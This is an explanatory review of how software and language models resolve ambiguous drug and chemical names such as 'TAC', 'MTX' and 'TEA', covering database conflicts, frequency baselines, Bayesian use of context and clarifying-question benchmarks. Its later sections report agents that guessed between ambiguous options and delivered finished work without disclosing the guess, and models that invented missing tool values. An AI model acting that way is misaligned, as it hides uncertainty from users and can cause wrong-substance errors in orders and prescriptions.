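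*Reconciling Inconsistent Molecular Structures from Biochemical Databases* (Eriksen, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes StructRecon, a program that starts with a compound's identifier and follows links between six databases to find its structure. The team tested it on 2,002 small molecules from a model of the bacterium *E. coli*. After removing differences in features such as charge and stereochemistry, the program found one structure for 1,459 molecules (73%), several for 486 (24%) and none for 57 (3%). When it kept stereochemistry, it found a single structure for only 492 (25%).

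For molecules with several structures, the program scores each one by the chance that a random walk along the database links reaches it. It accepts the highest-scoring structure only if the runner-up scores less than half as much. This settled 245 of the 486 conflicts and left 241 for a person to check. One database linked water to the oxide ion by mistake, but the ion's score was 7% of water's, so the program accepted water. It left one sulfur-containing sugar for manual checking even though the correct structure scored highest, because the runner-up's score was 59% as high. Eriksen and colleagues didn't check all of the accepted structures against an independent reference, so the combined 85% is the share of molecules that the program resolved, not its accuracy.

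### When several services make the same mistake

When services attach a name to the same structure, their agreement is evidence that the structure is correct only to the extent that they obtained it independently.

Suppose three services each attach the wrong structure to 5% of names. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong for about 0.7% of names (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), and they outvote the third only if they return the same wrong structure. But if two of the services copied their data from the third, all three return the same wrong structure for 5% of names. A program that counts votes would then be wrong as often as one that used a single service, but its users would have more confidence in the answers.

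LibreTexts' *Special Notes on Using Public Chemical Databases* warns students that public databases often exchange data and that errors in one often spread to others. Kim and colleagues say that depositors who copy from each other can easily defeat PubChem's vote, and that this happens "too often". For example, if several databases imported Fisher Scientific's m-xylene structure for mixed xylenes, they would all give the same wrong structure.

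Müller acknowledges that PubChem, CAS Common Chemistry and the US Environmental Protection Agency's CompTox database exchange names and CAS numbers. He still counts them as independent sources, partly because they search and process their data differently. These differences can explain why the databases sometimes disagree, but they don't make matching answers independent.

Services can also share software, so when OPSIN and the NCI resolver return the same structure for a systematic name, the NCI resolver may have obtained it from OPSIN. Another program, cholla_chem, offers a weighted vote in which PubChem has a default weight of two and the NCI resolver has a weight of one. These weights can favour a service the programmer trusts more, but they don't correct for shared data.

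Links between databases are not reliable enough to replace a comparison of structures. Akhondi and colleagues (2012) checked whether linked records in different databases contained the same structure. The structures matched in 25.8% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the databases, or 47.6% to 95.6% if the researchers ignored stereochemistry. The lowest figure, 25.8%, was for links from the NCGC collection to PubChem, where 1,527 compounds had more than one link. Among compounds with only one link, 79.3% matched.

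Cross-checks are more useful if a program records where each service got its structure and counts copies as one source. Even independent services can show only which substances their records list under a name. If they all returned methotrexate for "MTX", a doctor could still have meant mitoxantrone.

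## How often is the most common meaning wrong, and how much does context help?

How often people use a name for each substance is the simplest evidence of which one a writer meant. The most-common policy uses only this evidence and always picks the most common meaning, so its error rate is the share of uses with any other meaning.

Suppose the doctors in a dermatology clinic mean triamcinolone in 90% of the orders where they write "TAC", and tacrolimus in the other 10%. A program that always chooses triamcinolone is wrong in 10% of these orders, and every patient who should have had tacrolimus gets triamcinolone instead.

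A program given only the name can't do better than always choosing triamcinolone, which is wrong in 10% of orders. If it instead chose at random, picking triamcinolone nine times in ten to match the frequencies, it would be wrong in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of orders. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model that had learned the right frequencies could still make more errors than a simple table that lists the most common meaning of each name.

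### Frequencies from another hospital or department

If a program at hospital B always gives a name its most common meaning from hospital A, the program's error rate is the share of uses at B that have a different meaning. The next table adds a transplant ward to the made-up dermatology clinic.

| Where doctors write "TAC" | Orders | Triamcinolone | Tacrolimus | Error with the clinic's table | Error with a separate table for each department |
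|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology clinic | 800 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Transplant ward | 200 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

If the orders from both departments were pooled, triamcinolone would still be the most common meaning, so choosing it every time would give an average error rate of 27% across the hospital but 95% on the transplant ward. If the program also knew which department each order came from, the average would fall to 9%, even if nobody read the rest of the order.

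Real collections of notes can be just as lopsided. For *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, medical graduates labelled the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries, 939 from cardiology and 163 from general medicine. A frequency table from this sample would mostly describe how cardiologists write. *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification* draws one of its datasets from neurology patients at a Taiwanese hospital and includes the abbreviation "DM", which usually means diabetes mellitus but on cough medicines means dextromethorphan. Neurology notes probably contain few cough medicines, so a pharmacy that relied on them to interpret "DM" could mistake dextromethorphan for diabetes.

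Sometimes a meaning doesn't appear in the second hospital's notes at all. *Zero-Shot Clinical Acronym Expansion via Latent Meaning Cells* (2020) describes software trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston, and tested on notes from Minnesota. The researchers removed 8,976 Minnesota examples, a third of those that had passed all the other filters, because the abbreviations had meanings that didn't occur in the Boston notes. Some of the removed examples may have used meanings that did occur there, but the filter still made the test easier than real use, where a program can't discard abbreviations that its training data didn't cover.

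A small sample can also miss a rare meaning. If an abbreviation has a particular meaning in 2% of its uses, a random sample of 50 uses has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it. A hospital that checked 50 orders could wrongly conclude that the abbreviation had only one meaning.

### Measured error rates in hospital notes

Dictionaries make abbreviations look more ambiguous than they are in practice. *Training without training data* (2019) started with a crowd-sourced list of 80,000 medical abbreviations and 200,000 possible expansions. Removing abbreviations with only one expansion and those missing from a standard medical vocabulary left 30,974, so at least 39% of the abbreviations had several listed meanings. But many listed meanings are rare. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* describes most short forms in biomedical writing as having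 little or no ambiguity. The most frequent meaning is therefore a reasonable choice for most short forms, though a few are much more ambiguous.

The Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI) contains 500 snippets of text for each of 75 ambiguous acronyms, taken from notes at four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on 41 of these acronyms, both in CASI and in the Boston notes. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the acronyms.

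| Method | Minnesota (CASI) | Boston (MIMIC-III) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31% | 32% |
| Most common meaning | 79% | 51% |
| Clinical BioBERT | 42% | 40% |
| ELMo | 55% | 58% |
| Latent Meaning Cells | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-3 | 86% | not tested |
| Smaller model trained on GPT-3's answers | 90% | 78% |

Always choosing the most common meaning was wrong 21% of the time on the Minnesota notes and 49% on the Boston notes. The best method that used context cut these error rates to 10% and 22%.

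Three older language models that used context, Clinical BioBERT, ELMo and Latent Meaning Cells, did worse on the Minnesota notes than always choosing the most common meaning. They compared the text around the acronym with each possible expansion and chose the most similar one, so a weak resemblance could lead them to choose a rare meaning. A program needs to combine the context with how common each meaning is.

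The average also doesn't show how badly the most-common policy does on rare meanings. Agrawal and colleagues calculated macro F1 as well, which gives each meaning of an acronym equal weight. The most-common policy scored only 0.28 on CASI, compared with 0.69 for GPT-3 and 0.76 for the smaller model. Such a low score is expected. If an acronym has three meanings and the most common one accounts for 79% of uses, the policy scores 0.88 on that meaning and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.29.

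The Boston figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in a real hospital. Researchers labelled the abbreviations automatically by searching the notes for full terms, such as "physical therapy", replacing them with their acronyms and keeping the original terms as the correct answers. The frequencies therefore measure how often doctors spelled out each term, which may differ from how often they abbreviated it. For example, a doctor might always shorten a common term and spell out a rare one.

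GPT-3's score also depended on how the researchers matched its answers to the possible meanings. They gave it the whole snippet, asked it to expand the acronym, and chose the listed meaning that shared the longest run of characters with its answer. This helps when the model writes "right atria" and the list has "right atrium". It would be risky for chemical names, because it could match a correct answer of "triethanolamine" to triethylamine if the list omitted triethanolamine.

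These results are for general medical shorthand, such as "PT", and a separate figure for drug abbreviations is hard to find. A hospital would have to check a sample of its own orders to find out how often the most common meaning of "MTX" is wrong.

### How strong does a clue have to be?

The program can combine frequencies and context with Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds from the frequency table and multiplies them by how much more often a clue occurs with one candidate than with the other.

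In the dermatology clinic, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of triamcinolone. Suppose an order for "TAC" specifies an ointment. In the United States, tacrolimus for the skin comes only as an ointment, while triamcinolone comes as either a cream or an ointment. If 30% of the clinic's triamcinolone orders are for the ointment and the rest are for the cream, then 1,000 orders for "TAC" look like this:

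| Form on the order | Triamcinolone | Tacrolimus |
|---|---|---|
| Cream | 630 | 0 |
| Ointment | 270 | 100 |

The word "ointment" makes tacrolimus more likely, because it is 3.3 times as common in tacrolimus orders as in triamcinolone orders. But triamcinolone is still the better guess, with a probability of 270 ÷ 370 = 73%, because the odds were 9 to 1 in its favour before the dosage form was considered. A program that used the dosage form would make the same 100 errors as one that ignored it.

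The clue is still useful because it shows where the errors are. For the 630 cream orders, the program can rule out tacrolimus and choose triamcinolone. For the 370 ointment orders, it has a 27% chance of being wrong and should look for more information. The strength might identify the drug, since tacrolimus ointment comes in a 0.03% strength and triamcinolone ointment doesn't.

A program can give the same answers as one that always picks the most common meaning and still be much safer, if it also reports which answers are uncertain. Comparing only the overall accuracy of the two programs would miss this difference.

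### Scores of newer language models

More recent scores on CASI are lower than GPT-3's, but the test was harder. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, gave models 5,887 snippets covering 59 acronyms and 147 meanings. They reduced the number of examples with common meanings so that a program could no longer score well by learning which meaning was most frequent. They also asked the models to write the expansion without a list of choices. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered 76% correctly, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 64%.

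These scores aren't comparable with the 79% that the most-common policy achieved on the original snippets. If the new set had an equal number of examples for each meaning, always choosing the same meaning for each acronym would be right only 40% of the time (59 ÷ 147). Llama 3.3 was therefore far better than a fixed choice, but it gave the wrong expansion for about one snippet in four.

Jia and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, on 100 questions of their own about shorthand from hospital discharge notes. It answered 96% correctly, compared with 83% for Llama 3.3. They didn't run Claude on CASI because its training data might have included the dataset. The scores are encouraging, but the test mostly measures whether a model knows the shorthand. Some of the terms, such as "EOMI" (extraocular movements intact), have no other well-known meaning, so a model could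 answer them without choosing between candidates. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, and neither score shows how those models handle ambiguous drug names.

Scores also depend on the type of text. In *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives*, Chopard, Corcoran and Spasić (2024) trained a neural network on scientific abstracts. It reached an F1 score of 95% at choosing the meaning of acronyms in abstracts, but 74% when they used it to extract a list of acronym meanings from radiology reports. A high score on published papers therefore can't replace a test on clinical text. Because the two tasks differ, the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy falls in hospital notes.

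### When the document defines the name

The best clue is a definition in the same document. Jia and colleagues note that a CASI snippet might mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula". They consider this a flaw in the test because a model can copy the answer without knowing the abbreviation. A program that reads real notes, however, should copy the definition.

Papers on metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic linkers, often call the linker "L" or "H₂L". The same abbreviation refers to a different molecule in each paper, so a table of its most common meanings would be almost useless. *Reshaping MOFs Text Mining with a Dynamic Multi-Agents Framework* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used text patterns and a language model to find the linker's full name elsewhere in each paper. The program resolved 94.1% of these abbreviations in a test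 on 500 frameworks. Success ranged from 81.5% for papers from the American Chemical Society to 96% for papers from Wiley, which the researchers attribute to differences in writing style.

Compound numbers such as "1c" work the same way. ChemEAGLE, a program that extracts chemical reactions from papers, keeps a register of the structure for each number in an article. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the program put a methyl group in the wrong position when it assembled compound 1c from a drawing. The full name in the article's experimental section gave the right position, and the register kept that structure. If a number has two structures in one figure, or three or more in the article, the program doesn't use the register for it.

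Many short documents, like a prescription for "TAC 0.1% ointment" or a reagent list with "TEA" on it, don't define their abbreviations. The reader has to rely on weaker clues, such as the dose, the form or the other ingredients.

### How well does ChemEAGLE resolve reagent names?

When a drawing gives a reagent only by name, ChemEAGLE looks for its structure by checking a hand-made list of common abbreviations, then searching PubChem, then trying OPSIN. If all three fail, it uses a language model to generate the structure. For an ambiguous abbreviation, using the hand-made list is like always choosing the most common meaning, except that an editor picked the meaning instead of counting uses. This probably works well for reaction drawings, where "TEA" will nearly always mean triethylamine, but the same list could fail on a cosmetics recipe.

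Chen and colleagues audited the automatic lookups on 190 names that occurred 1,724 times in their benchmark. They left out the hand-made list to see how well the other methods worked.

| Result | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference structure | 1,509 | 87.5% |
| No structure found | 182 | 10.6% |
| Did not match the reference structure | 33 | 1.9% |

Most of the names without a structure were shorthand formulas for reagents, such as "KOtBu" for potassium tert-butoxide. The researchers examined the 33 mismatches and concluded that the reference records were wrong in all 33, so by their account the lookups never returned the wrong substance.

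The 87.5% would be lower for a chemist who needs the exact compound, because the comparison used only the part of the InChIKey that describes the molecular skeleton and would accept the wrong mirror-image form. The names also came from reaction drawings, where most readers would expect the ordinary laboratory meaning. But the figure is based on how often names occur, which makes it more useful than the database figures in the previous section, which weighted rare and common names equally.

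The team then tested the language-model step on 57 of the hardest names. The lookups had failed on 46 of them, and the other 11 were short abbreviations that web databases attach to more than one compound. The team removed 16 names with faulty reference structures or no possible answer. Seven models gave correct structures for 70.7% to 80.5% of the remaining 41. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of names.

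| Model | Correct | Valid structure, wrong compound | Invalid structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | 8 | 4 |

The best and worst models differ by only four names, which is too few to rank them reliably. The scores also combine the ambiguous abbreviations with the difficult formulas. If all 11 abbreviations remained in the test, Claude Sonnet 5 could have answered from three to 11 of them correctly, depending on how many of its eight errors were on abbreviations.

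Chen and colleagues estimate that the language-model step can add errors to at most about 2.6% of name occurrences. They multiply the 10.6% of occurrences that the lookups couldn't resolve by Gemini 3.7 Flash's 24.4% error rate on the hard names. This estimate is reasonable for names that have no match, but it doesn't cover ambiguous abbreviations for which PubChem or the hand-made list supplies the wrong compound, because the program then already has a structure and doesn't use the language model.

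### Why a validity check misses the wrong compound

ChemEAGLE accepts a structure from a language model only if RDKit, a chemistry software package, can read it. RDKit rejects a string that doesn't describe a possible molecule, for example because a ring never closes or a carbon atom has five bonds. In the test of hard names, this check caught two to four wrong answers per model and missed six to nine. Of the structures that passed, 15% to 24% belonged to the wrong compound.

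The RDKit check can't catch these errors because the structures themselves are valid. If a protocol calls for "TEA", a model could write CCN(CC)CC, which is triethylamine, or OCCN(CCO)CCO, which is triethanolamine. RDKit can read both, but it has no information about which compound the writer meant.

A program can do better than choosing the most common meaning if it uses the rest of the protocol. If the protocol lists "TEA (1.01 g, 10 mmol)", the program can divide the mass by the amount to get a molar mass of 101 g/mol. This fits triethylamine (101.19 g/mol) and rules out triethanolamine (149.19 g/mol). The same method separates the two meanings of many other abbreviations, but it can't separate isomers, which have the same molar mass.

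ChemEAGLE's output includes an error of this kind. In one example, a language model added a structure for catalyst "B27" to a passage of text, but the structure was an isomer of the catalyst shown in the drawing, a different compound with the same formula. The error didn't affect the program's reaction records because the program took the structure for those from the drawing.

ChemEAGLE also has a separate step that estimates whether each extracted reaction is correct. This step gave a medium or low score to 99% of the wrong reactions in which part of a molecule was still a placeholder, but to only 86% of those with a misread structure. Misread structures are harder to detect than placeholders because they usually look like ordinary molecules.

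### When the name and the structure disagree

An order or database record can contain both a name and a structure. The structure should help when the name is ambiguous, since it fits only one candidate. If a record for "TCEP" contains the structure of the flame retardant, a program can rule out the protein reagent. But a language model may ignore the structure.

In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) built a benchmark called ChemIDBench from 896 approved drugs. They studied seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including two trained for chemistry. In one experiment, they gave models the SMILES string of one drug and the name of another, then asked questions about the molecule. They published detailed results for six of the models.

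| Question | Answer that the researchers counted | With conflicting name and structure | With only the name or only the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug is it? | B, the drug named | 60.4–86.8% | not applicable |
| What does it treat? | B's use | 17.4–43.2% | 23.0–44.1% (name only) |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | correct for A's structure | 75.9–95.3% | 80.2–94.5% (structure only) |

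The models named drug A, the one whose structure they had received, in at most 1% of their answers. But they mostly used A's structure to answer the question about the benzene ring. A model could therefore describe the medical use of one drug and the chemical structure of another as if they belonged to the same compound.

Larger models weren't consistently better. The 72-billion-parameter model named drug B in 77.8% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the smallest model. Saadi and Wang didn't test larger commercial models, and the general-purpose models they used date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to the models companies now use in AI agents.

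The models followed the name partly because most of them couldn't identify drugs from SMILES strings, so they had little basis for rejecting a name that conflicted with the structure. When given only the structure and asked for the name, two of the models named a single drug correctly, and the best one named 72. Even the two chemistry models, which did best at this task, returned the name of drug B in 85.5% and 73.4% of the conflicting cases.

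Asking a model to look for a conflict was not a reliable safeguard either. Saadi and Wang asked models whether a name and a structure belonged to the same molecule. The models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of wrong names when the two drugs had similar structures, but did much better when the drugs were obviously different. When they had to choose between the right name and a wrong one, they were correct 56.4% to 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

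Ordinary software can do this comparison without a language model by computing the structure's InChIKey and checking it against the keys of all the candidates for the name. If the key matches one candidate, that candidate is the substance in the record, provided the structure is right. If it matches none, the record contains a conflict that the program should report. This check would catch a protein reagent filed under the wrong "TCEP", but not the Fisher Scientific error, because m-xylene is one of the candidates for "xylene".

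### Do models favour the better-known meaning?

Choosing the better-known meaning of a name is sensible when the model has an accurate estimate of how often each meaning occurs. It becomes a bias when the model learned those frequencies from a different kind of text, or relies on them despite strong clues to another meaning.

Language models learn mostly from public text, where medical abbreviations appear at very different rates than in hospital notes. Jia and colleagues estimated how many documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, use an abbreviation with a given meaning. They also counted how often the abbreviation appears in a large set of hospital discharge notes.

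| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma | Uses in discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain tumour | 204,479 | 1,824 |

"AVSS" is about six times as common as "GBM" in the discharge notes, but "GBM" occurs in about 17,000 times as many Dolma documents. This is the borrowed frequency table problem on a much larger scale. "GBM" can mean glioblastoma, a brain tumour, or glomerular basement membrane, part of the kidney's filter. A model trained mostly on uses of "GBM" in articles about brain tumours could assign the wrong meaning in a kidney clinic, where the tumour is rare.

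Jia and colleagues found that models did better on shorthand that occurs more often in their training text. This is consistent with a bias towards better-known meanings, but it doesn't prove one. A model might never have learned the rare meaning, in which case it could give any wrong answer or none. A direct test would use abbreviations with one common and one rare meaning, both known to the model, and provide equally clear context for each. There would be evidence of bias if the model replaced the rare meaning with the common one much more often than the reverse.

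The evidence on drug brand names is also indirect. Gallifant and colleagues (2024), cited by Jia and colleagues, found that language models are sensitive to whether a question uses a drug's brand name or its generic name. Those names are synonyms for the same drug, so the finding doesn't show what a model does with a brand name used for products with different ingredients in different countries.

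A test of ambiguous brand names could use Flomax. Half the questions would describe a patient who bought it in the United States, and half a patient who bought it in Italy when morniflumate was sold there under that name. The researchers would have to report the results for each half separately to expose a model that always answered "tamsulosin".

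## When does asking the user prevent the error?

Readers who are uncertain about an abbreviation are required by ISMP to clarify it with the person who used it. Nobody else can be sure which drug that person meant. A nurse who finds "MTX" in a chart can compare the dose with the diagnosis, but the pharmacist can do that too, so asking the nurse may only produce a second guess. Likewise, a clerk who forwards a reagent list may know nothing about the experiment.

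Asking another program can be worse, because it will usually answer even if it lacks the information to do so. Suppose one AI agent copies "TEA" from a protocol into an order, and a purchasing agent asks it which substance that means. The first agent has no information beyond the protocol. If it replies "triethylamine" because that is the most common meaning, the purchasing agent may record this guess as a confirmation.

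Sometimes the person using the name doesn't know which substance it means, like the New Zealand doctor who had to follow another hospital's "t-PA" protocol. A program should therefore record where each name came from, so it can send the question to someone who can answer it.

### Four steps that can fail

The ask policy works only if four steps succeed. The program has to detect that the name is ambiguous, list the intended substance among the candidates, word the question so that the person understands it, and get a correct answer. The table's success rates are made up, and each applies to cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

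| Step | Success rate | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the ambiguity | 80% | The program reads "TEA" as triethylamine and asks nothing |
| List the intended substance | 95% | The writer meant tetraethylammonium, which isn't on the list |
| Word the question | 95% | The person thinks the question is about the quantity |
| Get a correct answer | 97% | The person clicks the wrong line |

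All four steps succeed in 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 70% of cases. If people never clicked the wrong line, the total would rise only to 72%. If the program detected 95% of ambiguous names instead of 80%, the total would rise to 83%.

The other 30% of cases don't all end in a wrong-substance error. A program that misses the ambiguity will usually pick the most common meaning, which is often right. If the program asks but doesn't list the intended substance, the user may say so.

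### Do language models ask when they should?

Researchers have mostly studied clarifying questions in trivia, software and data analysis. None of the experiments below measured how often a model asks about an ambiguous drug or chemical name, so the rates they found may not hold for "MTX" or "TEA". *CLAM* (2022) does include a drug name, Aggrenox, in a prompt that teaches a model to recognise ambiguous questions. But the prompt's two descriptions of Aggrenox both seem to refer to the same combination of aspirin and dipyridamole, so the model would not need to ask which one the user meant.

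Many of the experiments test missing information rather than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) defines a request as ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user wants solved, and as underspecified if the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. For example, "Order 500 mL of TEA" is ambiguous because TEA can mean more than one substance, while "Order triethylamine" is underspecified because it gives no quantity.

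An agent may notice a missing quantity more easily than an ambiguous abbreviation. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from agents' instructions in several ways. Vague wording, such as "the file", often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail may have helped them realise that something was missing. An ambiguous abbreviation is more like the vague wording, because it fills the name field and looks complete.

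Models can also recognise an ambiguity without asking about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some involved a name shared by several unrelated characters, such as "Who is Ben Stone?" When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the models had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of the ambiguous cases.

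The models were instructed to answer directly, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently. The models also classified many clear questions as ambiguous, so a developer who used those classifications to decide when a model should ask for clarification would get many needless clarifying questions.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them ask even less often. This could be a problem for an agent that looks up "TEA" and retrieves a page about triethylamine, because the page isn't evidence that the writer meant triethylamine.

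The experiment most like choosing between two substances comes from data science. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 tasks that required predicting the values in one column of a table. It renamed the correct column "val_1" or "val_2", added a plausible decoy column with the other name, and told the agents to predict the "value". Five agents, including ones built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity.

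Anyone guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the number of errors is unsurprising. The more serious failure is that the agents produced finished work without saying they had guessed. A purchasing agent that guessed what "TEA" meant without saying so would place a valid order, and nothing in its output would prompt a chemist to check it.

Agents also invent missing values when a tool requires them. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models knew when to use a tool, ask for missing information or say that they couldn't help. GPT-4o chose correctly in 61% of cases. Several smaller open models asked for a missing value in more than half of the cases where they should have, but they still often made one up. For an ordering tool that requires a CAS number, the equivalent mistake would be to fill in 121-44-8, the number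 for triethylamine, for "TEA" without asking.

Models may become less likely to ask as a conversation gets longer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew as the dialogue continued.

### Missed and needless questions

A model that asked about everything would never miss an ambiguous name, so a fair test must also count needless questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) counted them on 500 software problems. Each agent received either the full description or a shortened version without important details. One prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and another told it that asking was critical to success.

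| Model | Needless questions, mild prompt | Missed questions, mild prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt | Missed questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The rate of needless questions is the percentage of full descriptions where the model asked, and the rate of missed questions is the percentage of shortened descriptions where it didn't. Stronger encouragement to ask lowered both rates for Claude Sonnet 4, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. Qwen never asked. A prompt that works for one model can fail for another, so a developer who switches models has to test the prompt again.

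Newer models still had trouble in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It has 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent could resolve only by asking. About a third of the gaps were ambiguous requests, and the rest were missing or contradictory information. The next table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

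| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant | Tasks completed when it could ask | Tasks completed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 86.0% |

On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps.

Completion rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to complete it. An order with one ambiguous name has only one gap, so the first column is a better guide to how often an agent would ask. Even that figure may be too low for names, because a lookup that returns three substances is a clearer warning than a puzzling phrase in a database manual.

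The agent also has to look up the name before it can see that warning. In database tasks run by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the tasks. Similarly, "TEA" may look unambiguous until a search returns several compounds.

Developers of a name-resolution program can use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to decide when to ask the user. The code can count the substances that match the name, rule out any that conflict with the dose, form or molar mass, and require a question if more than one remains. It can still miss a meaning that its databases lack, but it will treat the same order the same way every time.

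*CONTRA* (2026) takes a similar approach with coding agents, separating finding possible questions from deciding which ones are necessary. With each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, it scored higher than three other methods on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions. Methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. A question about a name is necessary if its answer would change what the program does. If a clerk only wants to know where the xylene is, and the laboratory keeps all its xylenes in one cupboard, the program doesn't need to ask which isomer the clerk means.

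Training can help too. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of when to use a tool, ask the user or decline. Its accuracy at this choice rose from 49% to 70%, and it remained about as good at using tools when it should. A simpler form of training made a smaller model too cautious, so it used tools correctly less often.

### How much does a question help?

Agents did better in all of these experiments when they could ask the user. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from tasks that agents could nearly always complete. With one detail missing, the agents completed 45% to 61% of the tasks, and being able to ask raised this by 11 to 32 percentage points. With two missing, they completed 35% to 44%, and being able to ask raised this by 27 to 42 points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 39% to 81%.

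In *Ambig-SWE*, agents solved up to 74% more problems when they asked questions, though the agents in that part of the study had to ask. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full descriptions. Stoisser and colleagues found that a single question recovered much of the performance agents had lost to ambiguity.

These gains would probably be smaller in a hospital or laboratory, because a language model played the user in all of these studies. It had the right information, was always available and was told to answer truthfully. The experiments therefore measure how well agents notice missing information and word their questions, but not how often a tired doctor chooses the wrong drug from a list.

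*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) examines missing facts about patients rather than ambiguous drug names. It reports that clarification improved answers on most measures but not all, and notes that rewording a question cannot add a fact the user never gave. A program that rewrites "MTX" as "methotrexate" before searching is also guessing what the user meant, even if the new query looks more precise.

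### Three ways to ask about MTX

Once a program has noticed that "MTX" is ambiguous, it can ask about it in several ways.

| Question | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you mean methotrexate?" | Quick to answer | A person who meant mitoxantrone may say yes without thinking |
| "Did you mean methotrexate, mitoxantrone or another drug?" | Shows the other meaning | The person may click the wrong line |
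| "What is the drug's full name, and what is it for?" | Doesn't depend on the program's list | Takes longer, and the answer may need checking |

When a question mentions only one drug, a person who meant another has to notice the mistake and correct it. In the New Zealand stroke case, the senior doctor said yes to tenecteplase because he thought the question was about a heart attack. Asking him "Which drug do you give for a stroke, and at what dose?" might have exposed the misunderstanding, because he would have had to name the drug himself.

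A list of candidates works better if it includes a fact that distinguishes them. *CLAMBER* (2024) gives the example of asking whether the user means "the Nile river or the board game". For "TEA", the program could offer triethylamine (a thin, flammable liquid), triethanolamine (a thick liquid used in skin creams), tetraethylammonium chloride (a solid salt) and "another substance". For "xylene", the list has to include the mixture as well as the three isomers.

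Some lists of matches are too long to be useful. PubChem has 22 compounds for "vitamin B12", and few people could choose among them by their systematic names. The program could first ask what the person needs the vitamin for, then show only the forms that suit that use.

The open question avoids these problems, and asking what the drug is for can reveal a mistake in the name itself. One prescriber confused "tPA" with "TXA". If the order form had asked for the drug's purpose, "tranexamic acid, for stroke" would have looked suspicious.

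A program can combine the open question with a final check. *Spoken Dialogue System for Medical Prescription Acquisition on Smartphone* (2023) describes French software that lets a doctor dictate a prescription. The software searches for the drug by brand or nonproprietary name and matches it to one product code. If it finds nothing, it prompts the doctor to start again. At the end, it shows the drug's full name for confirmation. Asking the doctor to confirm a full name they have already said is safer than replying to "MTX" with "Did you mean methotrexate?"

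### Choosing the right question

Models sometimes identify an ambiguity and then ask about something else. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) gives examples in which a model worked out that the answer depended on a detail such as the country or year but didn't mention it in its question. In one case, the model asked which book a title referred to, but that did not resolve the ambiguity.

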